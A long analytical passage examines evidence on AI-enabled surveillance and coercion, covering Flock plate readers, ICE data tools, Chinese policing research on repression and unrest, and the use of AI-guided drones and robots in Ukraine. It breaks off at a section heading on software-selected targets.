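Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* reports that 149 cities and counties responded by cancelling or rejecting Flock contracts or switching cameras off between January and August 2026, more than half of them in August. Flock has cut its standard data retention period from 30 days to seven, and from January 2027 it will require police to use a tool that flags unusual searches. Los Angeles and Denver dropped Flock but kept scanning plates with equipment from its competitor Axon, according to NPR's *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026).

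### Evidence that the cameras help

According to FOX 9's *How many Flock cameras are in Minnesota?*, a Flock spokesperson said in September 2026 that the company's technology had helped solve about a million crimes and reunite about 10,000 missing people with their families. Pew gives a more cautious estimate for 2025, that the cameras helped with over a million investigations. Looking up a plate during an investigation does not mean the crime was solved, and neither figure shows how many cases the police would have solved without the cameras. Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* claims that the company helped solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. Koebler's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* (2024) reports that a researcher who oversaw the study behind this figure later questioned its methods.

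Supporters of Flock cameras like to cite San Francisco most. The city began installing the cameras in March 2024. Between January–August 2022 and the same months of 2026, car thefts there fell by almost 59% and break-ins by more than 82%. But Rosalsky (2026), in *Car crimes in San Francisco have dropped*, points out that the city also got a tougher district attorney and put more patrols in the places where thieves broke into tourists' cars.

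The most ambitious study so far, by the crime researchers Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, compares more than 200 police jurisdictions that adopted Flock with others that didn't. It finds that vehicle theft fell by about 11% in the first year. The study has not been peer reviewed. Flock Safety supplied the data on where and when its cameras went live, but says it did not pay for the research or shape the results. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) argues that the study doesn't demonstrate a causal effect, and Ingraham's *Do Flock cameras actually reduce crime?* (2026) argues that the study's limits rule out firm conclusions. Ingraham's employer is suing San Jose over its cameras, so he isn't neutral. But comparisons of this kind can overstate the cameras' effect, because cities tend to buy cameras when thefts are unusually high, and unusually high numbers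 tend to fall by themselves.

Evidence on whether licence plate readers help solve crimes is mixed. National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* summarises earlier work, which found that the readers may help police solve car thefts and robberies, depending on factors such as where the cameras stand and how officers use them. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* relays figures that a local outlet took from FBI data. Atlanta's police solved 9.9% of car thefts in 2021 and 10.2% in 2025, while the number of cameras grew eightfold. These figures cover one city with no comparison group, and a wave of thefts of easily stolen Kias came in between, but they are still hard to reconcile with the larger claims made for the cameras.

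A modest effect on car theft seems plausible. The case for the cameras is also strong when a family reports someone missing and knows the plate. Neither benefit obviously requires storing everyone's movements. To find a stolen car, a plate reader only has to compare each passing plate with a list of wanted ones, and it can delete the rest immediately. New Hampshire requires roughly this, with deletion within three minutes, and volunteers have mapped only 13 Flock cameras there. Detectives do need the stored history when they first learn of a suspect's car days after a crime, but that history also lets an agency trace people who were never suspects.

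### Phone locations and immigration databases

Many apps send their users' coordinates and a number that identifies the phone to advertising companies, which are often the source of the location data that brokers sell. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2020 that ICE and Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, were using such data to look for migrants and smugglers. In one successful case, the data showed phones that seemed to cross the Mexican border underground, through what turned out to be a drug tunnel ending in a closed fried-chicken restaurant in Arizona.

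The Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint in 2024 against the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold to federal agencies. The commission noted the company's claim to process 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones worldwide. This is a sales claim, and it implies an average of 17 signals per phone per day, or less than one an hour. Individual phones vary widely, since one with a weather app that often shares its location can report its position every few minutes, while one whose owner has refused permission may report nothing.

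The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had broken privacy rules when using phone location data. Staff shared passwords, and one employee used the data to track co-workers. ICE later said it had stopped using such data. In 2025, according to 404 Media, it bought access to Webloc, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it, and follow one of them to where it is kept overnight. This doesn't require advanced AI, because the software only has to match coordinates with a shape. AI helps more with the next step of identifying the phone's owner and working out what the visits mean.

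ICE also uses records that don't depend on people carrying anything. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology estimated in *American Dragnet* (2022) that the agency had access to the driving-licence data of three in four adults. It could also find the addresses of about as many, the report estimated, from records made when they connected gas, electricity, phone or internet.

The software company Palantir supplies the tools that combine such records. In 2025 ICE gave it a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport, tracking each case and checking who has left the country. The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance* reports that critics worry ICE could just as easily use the system against any other group the government flags as a concern. Little in the design would prevent this, because software that ranks people by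 immigration status can also rank them by other traits it has data on. The contract documents describe what ICE wants from the system, but they are not evidence of how well it works.

More is known about a second Palantir tool, ELITE. According to 404 Media, it shows officers a map of people they might deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their listed address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. Officers can use the map to pick a neighbourhood with many possible targets, which makes a raid more productive but also brings them to the homes of other people when the addresses are out of date. ICE officers also carry a face-recognition app, which 404 Media reports once returned two different names for the same detained woman.

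### City policing in China

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, calls the Chinese system the largest of its kind in the world. According to Weber, police officers increasingly work in command centres, where they view data that AI has gathered and sorted, and send out patrols based on what they see. Drones fly over the cities, and language models are beginning to take over some of the work of coordinating the units. Weber expects that in the future robots will arrest dissidents and the Communist Party will set up a national command centre. He describes the present system as corrupt and costly, and says it takes a lot of human effort to run.

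Estimates of the number of cameras run to hundreds of millions, but they come from market researchers and usually include cameras owned by shops and landlords. Tenders are better evidence, since Chinese police forces have published many of them. ChinaFile, a magazine of the Asia Society, studied about 76,000 procurement notices. In 2022 the New York Times, using a larger set, found one in which the police of Fujian province estimated that they had 2.5 billion images of faces in storage at any time, which would be about 60 for each of the province's roughly 40 million people. A tender can show what a police force wanted and what it thought it already had, but not whether the cameras were switched on or the matches were right.

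Outsiders know most about the system in Xinjiang, the western region of China where the state detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials there used to feed a central policing database and had it reverse engineered in 2019. Officials used the app to record details such as blood type and the colour of a person's car, and it flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours. According to a leaked police bulletin, in one week in June 2017 the system listed 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and arrested 706. Outsiders cannot check how many had done anything wrong, but officials who sent almost two in three flagged people to camps within days were not examining their cases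 closely.

Other claims about Xinjiang are less well supported. In 2020, IPVM, a trade publication that covers video surveillance, found a document in which Huawei and a face-recognition company recorded a successful test of an alarm for Uyghur faces. Huawei replied that it was only a test. The document shows that companies built and tested this function, but not that any city used it.

Coercion in Xinjiang in 2017 also required many people. The most intensive surveillance that outsiders have been able to document went along with a huge expansion of the police. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs that the region's government advertised in a single year, or about one for every 240 inhabitants, on top of its existing police. The software produced names, but people had to stop drivers, visit homes and guard camps. Language models could not yet do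 much of the paperwork, so this case doesn't show how many staff a newer system would need.

### What continuous monitoring would take

None of these systems tracks everyone all the time. Twenty billion scans a month come to a little over two sightings per day for each of the roughly 290 million registered vehicles in the United States. The country has about four million miles of public road and roughly one Flock camera for every 35 miles, though the cameras are concentrated on busy roads. Georgia has 80 mapped cameras per 100,000 residents and New York State has 10, while Alaska has only one in the whole state. Two sightings a day will reveal a commute and often a visit to a protest, but not whom the driver met there.

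Combining the systems would fill some of the gaps, but their records often don't match. In 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people. According to court filings, the IRS matched about 47,000 (fewer than 4%). Rival plate-reader companies also keep separate databases, and Phoenix police used both Flock's and one from Motorola. An AI analyst could cheaply resolve many of the mismatched names and missing numbers, but it can't grant permission to connect two databases. Lee's Summit, a Missouri city with 55 Flock cameras, now requires a written agreement from any agency that wants to search its data.

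Someone also has to act on what the systems find. Atlanta has more than 5,000 Flock cameras, but its police solve only about one car theft in ten. An alert that a stolen car has passed a junction is of little use if no patrol is nearby. More cameras produce more alerts, and the police will have to ignore most of them unless they have more officers or machines that can do officers' work. A government that concentrates on a few thousand opponents has an easier task, because it can ignore the alerts about stolen cars.

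People can avoid much of this tracking with some effort. EFF suggests that protesters walk, cycle, share a lift or take public transport, and leaving a phone at home keeps the march out of its location records. Professional criminals have the most reason to learn these habits and ordinary people the least, so the records are probably most complete for people with nothing to hide. Someone who takes these precautions only on the day of a demonstration also breaks their routine, which software can detect.

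## Whether surveillance gives control

A government that knows who opposes it can use that knowledge in three ways. It can deter opposition, because people hold back when they think the state may see and punish them. It can repress selectively, with police arresting or harassing organisers before a protest forms. It can also reward selectively, with officials directing jobs, licences and benefits to the people whose loyalty takes the least to win.

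Deterrence works only if people suspect they are being watched, but it can work even if nobody looks at the footage. Selective repression works even on people who don't suspect surveillance, but the police need correct names and enough officers to act on them. Selective reward requires officials to know roughly what each person would accept.

### Deterrence

A well-known measurement of how surveillance deters people comes from a democracy. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jon Penney then studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. He reported in 2016 that views of these articles had fallen by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and that a rising trend had turned into a falling one, although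 reading them was legal. Some of the drop may have had other causes, because interest in terrorism follows the news. Readers also give up very little by skipping an encyclopaedia article, so the study is weak evidence about people who care enough to march.

Penney's recent book, *Chilling Effects*, lists four things that make people censor themselves: surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority. Schneier on Security argues that AI will combine all four, each adding to the others. A sign saying that cameras are in use is much easier to ignore than a police message that names you and describes what you did last night, especially if you can't tell what else the police know. The essay quotes Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle predicting that constant recording will keep citizens on their best behaviour.

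The essay's main concern is that surveillance could hinder social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana went from illegal to widely accepted partly because some people broke the law and others saw that little harm came of it. If a system recorded and fined every violation, fewer people would break the law. This is plausible, but the evidence is examples rather than measurements. The essay also says these technologies are too new to have a historical precursor, which is a reason for caution in predicting that they will "suffocate" democratic societies.

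Some evidence from China suggests that surveillance keeps people out of politics. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises work by the political scientist Xu Xu, who compared digital surveillance with surveillance by human agents in an experiment and found that both deterred political participation. He checked the result against a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 explosion in the port city of Tianjin. He concluded that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because people find it less intrusive than human surveillance.

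Whether surveillance gives control may depend on what people think it is for. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two experiments with more than 2,000 Chinese internet users. They asked about four increasingly intrusive control measures, starting with cameras in public areas, and told some respondents that the state meant to use them for control. They argue that people weigh the risks against the benefits. A weakness of all such surveys is that people who fear the state may also be afraid to tell a researcher so.

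Deterrence may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they regulate themselves and watch each other, but that the effect weakens as they get used to the cameras and revise their estimate of the risk. A driver who passes a speed camera every day without being fined may stop slowing down. If Chen and Zhan are right, a ruler who wants lasting deterrence has to keep punishing people.

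### What the Stasi left behind

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch 2019; journal version 2021) uses differences in the number of Stasi informers between East German counties to study how surveillance affects people over decades. In the 1980s, informers made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, with a range of 0.12% to 1.03%.

Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already distrustful or poor, which would make a direct comparison of all counties misleading. Each Stasi district office decided how heavily to watch its territory, so similar counties on opposite sides of a border could have quite different numbers of informers. To exclude purely local reasons for recruitment, the researchers also predicted each county's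 informer density from the average in the rest of its district. They found no sign that the more heavily watched county in a pair had already been different in the 1920s and 1930s, for example in unemployment or election turnout.

They then followed people who had lived in these counties before the Berlin Wall fell. In the survey waves of 2003 and 2008, people from counties with one standard deviation more informers (about 0.14 percentage points) trusted strangers a tenth of a standard deviation less. Over the two decades after 1990, they were less interested in politics, earned €84 less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

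None of these outcomes measures obedience to the East German state, but they suggest how surveillance could make opposition harder without arrests, because people who distrust strangers will find it difficult to organise with them. The effect on trust is small, though, and may not carry over to cameras and software. Stasi informers were often colleagues or friends, so anyone who learned of the spying had good reason to distrust other people. Someone whose messages a computer reads has reason to distrust the state and the phone company, but not the neighbours. A ruler who used AI analysts instead of informers might therefore avoid some of the economic damage that the Stasi did, but people might also be less suspicious of each other and find it easier to organise.

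### Arresting organisers early

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that rulers of stable dictatorships know that some citizens are radical opponents and many more are mildly dissatisfied, but can't tell which are which. They can't arrest everybody, so they spend money on clinics, pensions and farming, hoping the moderates won't protest. If surveillance can identify the radicals, arresting them becomes cheaper than keeping everybody content. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance leads to more political arrests and less spending on public welfare.

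Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that reached different counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and its second added street cameras. He compared changes in spending and arrests in counties that had the system with changes in counties that did not yet have it. The comparison is valid only if spending and arrests would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the system.

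After the first phase, counties with the system spent between 4% and 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts, depending on the statistical model. In the second phase, they had about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners a year. This nearly doubles the average of 0.13, but it amounts to about one extra prisoner per decade in a county of half a million people. The prisoner database contains 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Human rights organisations supplied the names, and they must have missed many others.

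In the first phase, the average county with the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than it otherwise would have, and about 31 million less on welfare. Welfare budgets still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Xu concludes that better information for the government makes citizens of a dictatorship worse off, including those the police never bother. The ruler had provided moderates with clinics and pensions to keep them quiet, and he has less need to do so once the organisers are in jail.

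The spending data stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete, so they can't show whether the change lasted. The arrest data run longer, but most of the counties with new cameras got them in the last wave, which finished in 2012. Xi Jinping took power late that year, and *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes increasing suppression of civil rights from then on. A national crackdown could also produce Xu's result, because it would raise arrests most in cities, where activists tend to live and where the programme put most of its cameras. Xu reports that the result holds when he leaves out city districts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since the remaining counties also differ in how urban they are.

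Xu also found that grain output grew about 5% less in the counties with cameras. He takes this as a sign that local governments were neglecting agriculture, but these counties may have been turning farmland into factories and housing, in which case grain output would have grown more slowly even without the cameras. This makes his evidence on welfare weaker than his evidence on arrests.

By 2017, the counties with and without cameras again had the same number of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may have already jailed most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. He cannot tell from his data which explanation is right, and the two would have very different implications for the ruler.

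### Facial recognition and unrest in China

More arrests don't necessarily mean fewer protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of surveillance on unrest more directly. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global news-event database, and 28,023 purchase contracts between security agencies, including the police, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

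They first showed that unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition. When a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding counties) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies signed 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter. Places with a lot of facial recognition therefore often have a lot of unrest, so simply comparing places would make the technology look useless or even harmful.

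To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder help predict whether a particular prefecture will have some too. Nobody chooses the weather, so it slightly raises or lowers the chance of unrest at random. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts. Where the police had more high-resolution cameras as well, the reduction was more than half.

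Beraja and colleagues also ran checks that make other explanations less likely. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, so the result can't be explained simply by well-run, modern cities having less unrest. Past unrest also did not change a prefecture's response to the weather.

In the same study, buying cameras without facial recognition had no detectable effect on unrest. If seeing cameras were enough to keep people at home, these should have had some effect. Identification seems to have mattered more, which fits early arrests better than deterrence by visible equipment. But people may also have heard that the local police could now recognise faces, and the study can't distinguish those whom the police stopped from those who chose to stay at home.

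The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the margin of error runs from almost zero to about a half. The purchases, unlike the weather, are also not random. A police chief who buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers or put more pressure on activists' families, and some of the effect attributed to the software would then come from those measures. Beraja and colleagues checked that past police hiring didn't explain their finding, but they could not check everything that a police force does.

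News reports are also an imperfect count of unrest. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. A police force that gets better at keeping reporters away would reduce reported unrest even if people protested as much as before. Censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because censors are probably stricter about some kinds of event than others, and Beraja and colleagues found similar results for all three. They conclude that AI is one component of China's coercive capacity, but say it isn't the main source of the country's political stability.

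Government purchases of these systems to suppress protest also helped to improve the technology. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for private customers.

### Rewards for the loyal

Selective reward has the least evidence behind it, and Xu gives reasons why rulers seldom rely on it. The cost rises with every opponent they buy off, and radicals cost more than others. Neither side can trust the other, because the ruler can withdraw the reward once the danger has passed and the opponent can take the money and protest later. Neighbours who get nothing may become angrier. Roads and clinics avoid most of these problems because they serve everybody.

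Rulers can more easily take benefits away from opponents they can identify. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It put the list into a simple program called Maisanta and distributed it throughout the bureaucracy. Xu cites research which found that after the list came out, the earnings of the people on it fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The government needed only a searchable list and officials willing to consult it, not AI or prisons. The figures show that people lost earnings and jobs because of their political choices, but not that anybody became more loyal.

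### Unpredictable people

Weber doubts that any system can fully control China's population. He argues that people will remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials blunder and cause economic or personal distress.

A ruler doesn't have to predict who will become angry, though, if the police can identify people soon after they start to act. Beraja and colleagues studied responses to a particular mix of weather and distant unrest that the police could not plan for. Facial recognition still seems to have reduced the response, but it didn't eliminate it, and people whose decision to protest depends on the weather probably have fairly mild grievances. The study is therefore poor evidence about a banking collapse or a famine, which are closer to what Weber has in mind.

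### What fear hides from the ruler

The economist Timur Kuran argued that people who fear punishment pretend to support the government, so a repressive ruler doesn't know how many people oppose him. Surveillance could make this worse. If people know that software reads their messages, they will pretend there too, and an AI analyst will report that few people oppose the ruler.

Xu accepts that repression may lead people to hide their views, and suggests two ways for a ruler to limit this. The police can keep most arrests secret, so that fewer people realise they need to hide their views, and publicise only a few to frighten the rest. They can also hide the surveillance itself. Both methods weaken deterrence, because people are not frightened by what they don't know about, so a ruler has to decide how much deterrence to give up for better information.

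Surveillance of behaviour reduces this problem because movements and contacts are harder to fake than opinions. It helps the police find an existing group of opponents and its organisers. It is much less useful for estimating how many apparently loyal people would join a protest if one began, because those people have done nothing yet and may not know themselves whether they would join.

### The protests of November 2022

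On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many people in China believed that COVID-19 lockdown barriers had stopped residents from escaping. Crowds gathered in Urumqi the next day, and within two days there were protests in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities and on many university campuses. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they weren't allowed to say, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to resign. The protests began in the region with the most intensive police surveillance that outsiders have documented, and spread through cities full of cameras.

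China's protests of November 2022 are strong evidence that open protest is possible under heavy surveillance. Covid lockdowns had given millions of people the same grievance, and a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi prompted many of them to act at once, so the police had no small group of organisers to arrest beforehand. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors and software very little to search for.

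Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. Protesters in Beijing and Shanghai soon received calls and visits from officers, who seemed to have traced them through their phones, and police stopped people in the street to check for foreign apps. Over the following weeks, police quietly detained some participants, including a young book editor in Beijing. No protests as widespread followed in the next few months.

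But in early December the government met the protesters' main demand by abandoning most of its COVID restrictions. It had other reasons, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were hurting the economy, but the protesters may still have brought the decision forward. If so, the regime gave way to pressure even though surveillance helped it find and punish people who had defied it.

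### Too few enforcers

A warning of a planned protest is useful only if the police have officers to send. Xu describes how, when a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the Golden Shield system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the traveller. Deng and colleagues describe Xi's surveillance state as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations, so it still depends on people in each neighbourhood.

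Studies of China give mixed evidence on whether better surveillance reduces the number of enforcers. In Xu's data, spending on police and courts rose after the Golden Shield arrived, as one would expect if identifying more people created more work. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs. The two results cover different periods and technologies, and a force can spend more while hiring fewer people if it pays for equipment or higher salaries. Neither study measures how many officers it took to prevent a protest.

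The best reply to the objection is that stopping a protest before it starts takes far fewer officers than controlling it once a crowd has formed. Two officers can detain an organiser at home, while a crowd of 10,000 may require several thousand. If Xu's count of political prisoners is roughly right, a handful of extra arrests in each county was enough to make a large proportional difference. Early arrests work only while opposition depends on a few organisers, which was not the case in November 2022.

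The enforcers may also have less say in what they do. Sania and colleagues found that users of the systems they compared often did not follow rules meant to keep a human check on the results. An officer who detains whoever appears on a screen exercises little judgement. A ruler who still needs officers could find them less of an obstacle if each one handles a single name and never sees the whole list. But to control protests that have already become large, a ruler still needs many people, or machines that can replace them.

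### From facial recognition to language models

All the measurements of unrest and arrests above predate the spread of large language models. The internet monitoring Xu studied relied largely on keyword searches, and Beraja and colleagues studied face-matching software. Newer work does not provide comparable measurements. Sania and colleagues, for example, did not measure whether people protest less under the systems they compared.

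Language models would probably help most with selective repression, because finding organisers was the hard part and much of the evidence about them is in messages that nobody had time to read. But the effects may not be much larger than those of earlier surveillance, which may have led to most of the easy arrests. Chinese police could already identify dissidents who wrote under their own names or travelled to Beijing to complain. The people they missed are presumably better at hiding, and false flags are most common in searches for such rare targets.

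Deterrence is harder to predict because it depends on what people believe. Until recently, someone complaining to a friend in a private chat could reasonably assume that no official would read the message. Once people know that a government can afford to have software read everything, they may become more careful, even in a country where no such system exists. If the system exists but rarely leads to punishment, Chen and Zhan's argument about habituation suggests that they will relax again.

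AI surveillance might change selective reward the most, though there is no direct evidence yet. Officials have favoured benefits for everybody partly because they didn't know what each person wanted. An AI analyst could estimate that one family would be satisfied with a school place and another with a building permit. Officials could then give less in each bargain, but neither side would have a new reason to trust the other to keep it.

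It is also uncertain how far the findings apply outside China. Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships without large income from natural resources, where the police can detain an organiser without convincing an independent court. In a democracy, the same list of names might lead to arrests, a lawsuit or a newspaper story, depending on who gets hold of it and what they can legally do with it.

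## Drones and other flexible tools of coercion

Police forces have always sent officers to deal with the people on their lists, but a ruler who wants to depend on fewer people would rather send machines. Many weapons would not help him, because to keep a city obedient he needs a flexible coercive tool, a means of force that he can aim at chosen people, use at different strengths and move between tasks. It must also need few operators. Six kinds of force differ greatly on these four criteria.

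| Tool | Can its user aim it at one person? | Strengths between a warning and killing | Other tasks | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | No | None | None | A few to launch it, thousands to guard and maintain the force |
| Tank | Rarely without harming others | Few | Some, such as blocking a road | A crew of three or four, plus mechanics and fuel supply |
| Riot squad | Yes | Many | Many | Dozens |
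| Armed quadcopter | Yes, mostly outdoors | Almost none | Many, with a change of equipment | A small team |
| Police drone with non-lethal equipment | Yes for watching and warning, poorly for gas | Some | Many | A pilot, plus officers to follow up |
| Ground robot | Yes, if it can get there | Depends on its equipment | Many, on suitable ground | Usually at least one operator |

The riot squad does best on every measure except numbers. Its members can order a crowd to move, push it back, or remove one person from it, and they can guard an embassy when the streets are quiet. A tank has far more firepower but gives its crew far fewer options. On 5 June 1989, the day after the army cleared Tiananmen Square in Beijing, a man carrying shopping bags stood in front of a column of tanks. The driver of the lead tank could crush him or stop, and he stopped. People on foot eventually led the man away.

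An armed quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, can attack one person without wrecking the street. Ukrainian units turn the same small drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing its equipment, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But its uses against people are limited to watching them, threatening them or trying to kill them.

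Security forces can use drones to disperse crowds. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on crowds at the Gaza border in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same in February 2024 to farmers marching on Delhi. Because gas drifts, it can disperse a crowd but can't target one person in it. The uses of ground robots depend on their equipment. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot made for bomb disposal.

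### Why the biggest weapon can't rule a city

Few people would believe a ruler who threatened his own rebellious capital with a nuclear missile, because the strike would destroy the city he wanted to rule, along with his officials, his supporters and much of his tax revenue. Like punishing whole districts, the threat would give nobody a reason to be loyal, since loyal residents would suffer with the rebels. It would also be out of proportion to most of what a ruler wants from people, such as paying a tax or staying away from a march.

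The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, and they were useless against the crowds in Vilnius and Moscow. Nuclear weapons can help a repressive government indirectly, by discouraging other countries from intervening. But a weapon that can harm one person without harming people nearby is more useful for controlling a population at home.

### From remote control to coordinated groups

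Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching its camera feed in goggles or on a screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper, calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's drones, ground robots and robot boats share. If jamming, distance or a hill cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course.

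Automatic guidance can steer a drone through the end of its flight even if it loses its link to the pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot selected a moving car on his screen, the software locked on to it, and he let go of the controls as the drone flew itself to the car. The software can do this over the last 500 metres. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and still hit a Russian tank. Companies and newspapers often call such drones autonomous, although a person still selects the target.

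With more autonomy, people choose only the area and software selects the targets within it. The Harpy selects radars in this way. Radars emit signals that are easy to recognise, but recognising a vehicle, a building or a person in a camera image is much harder.

Drones can also coordinate with each other. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and set the timing of the attack among themselves. Three is far fewer than the packs of thousands that McAuliffe worries about. Coordination could save a lot of labour by letting one person direct a whole group, and a person can still select the group's target.

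### How much the software helps in Ukraine

Drones fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's 2026 paper. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) takes its higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. He is calling for an "Army of Robots", so he has a reason to emphasise what machines can do. Both figures include drones that people steer all the way to the target.

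More drones are using AI guidance, but nobody has published a reliable count of them. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while the country was building nearly two million drones a year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. McAuliffe writes that AI-guided drones still seem to be a small percentage of all those used so far. That total includes the early years of the war, so their current share could be much higher. Trench Art, a newsletter, says that short-range FPV drones began to get AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

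A single unnamed defence source told the defence publisher Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Hornets can fly more than 200 kilometres. If the source is right, the technology is well past the experimental stage, at least against targets far behind the front.

The best-known figures on accuracy come from CSIS's 2025 report. Drones steered by pilots all the way hit their targets 10% to 20% of the time, while drones with autonomous navigation hit them 70% to 80% of the time. Units could therefore often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The report draws on interviews with military officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, rather than on a controlled trial. The standard for a hit was also loose, since Ukrainian forces expected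 a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. That may be accurate enough for hitting a truck in a field, but much less so for targeting one man in a crowded street when the ruler wants to keep the bystanders' support.

Automatic guidance has increased how much a drone crew can do without making crews much smaller. According to a 2026 CSIS paper, a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. A crew that flies eight drones a day would hit about one target at a success rate of 15% and six at 75%, so at the higher rate an army would need only a fifth as many crews for the same number of hits.

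Training has also become much shorter. According to the 2025 report, a soldier can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. This matters for domestic coercion because a commander can easily replace a pilot who refuses an order if the replacement needs only a day's training.

According to the same report, AI saves the most labour outside drones, in extracting intelligence from sound and text, where it replaces 99% of human labour. The true figure may be lower, but a large saving is consistent with what machine reading costs elsewhere, and it suggests that analysts' work is easier to automate than soldiers' work.

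### Where the machines still fail

Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone pilot, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that performed poorly with vehicles on uneven ground. The Lupynis test suggests that developers have made progress with moving targets, but it took place in a field outside Kyiv rather than at the front, and a company employee was driving the car. CSIS's 2025 report also describes sensors that fail in harsh weather and software that loses fast or camouflaged targets.

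Errors become more dangerous the longer a drone flies without supervision. *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes an expert who expects drones to still need operators in the short and medium term. He warns that if a drone flies 200 kilometres alone and something goes wrong, it could threaten civilians or its own side's troops.

Ground robots are less advanced. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a position by themselves for the first time and that Russian soldiers had surrendered to them. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026)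 said the announcement was mainly a PR move.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains why infantry are hard to replace. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks and can't climb or jump. Operators control them by radio, which an enemy can jam, or by cable, which limits their range and can break. The robots are most useful for carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded and clearing mines. RAND adds that they don't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although an operator survives when the robot is destroyed. A ruler who used such robots against a crowd would still need enforcers, but they would be safer.

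### When software selects the target

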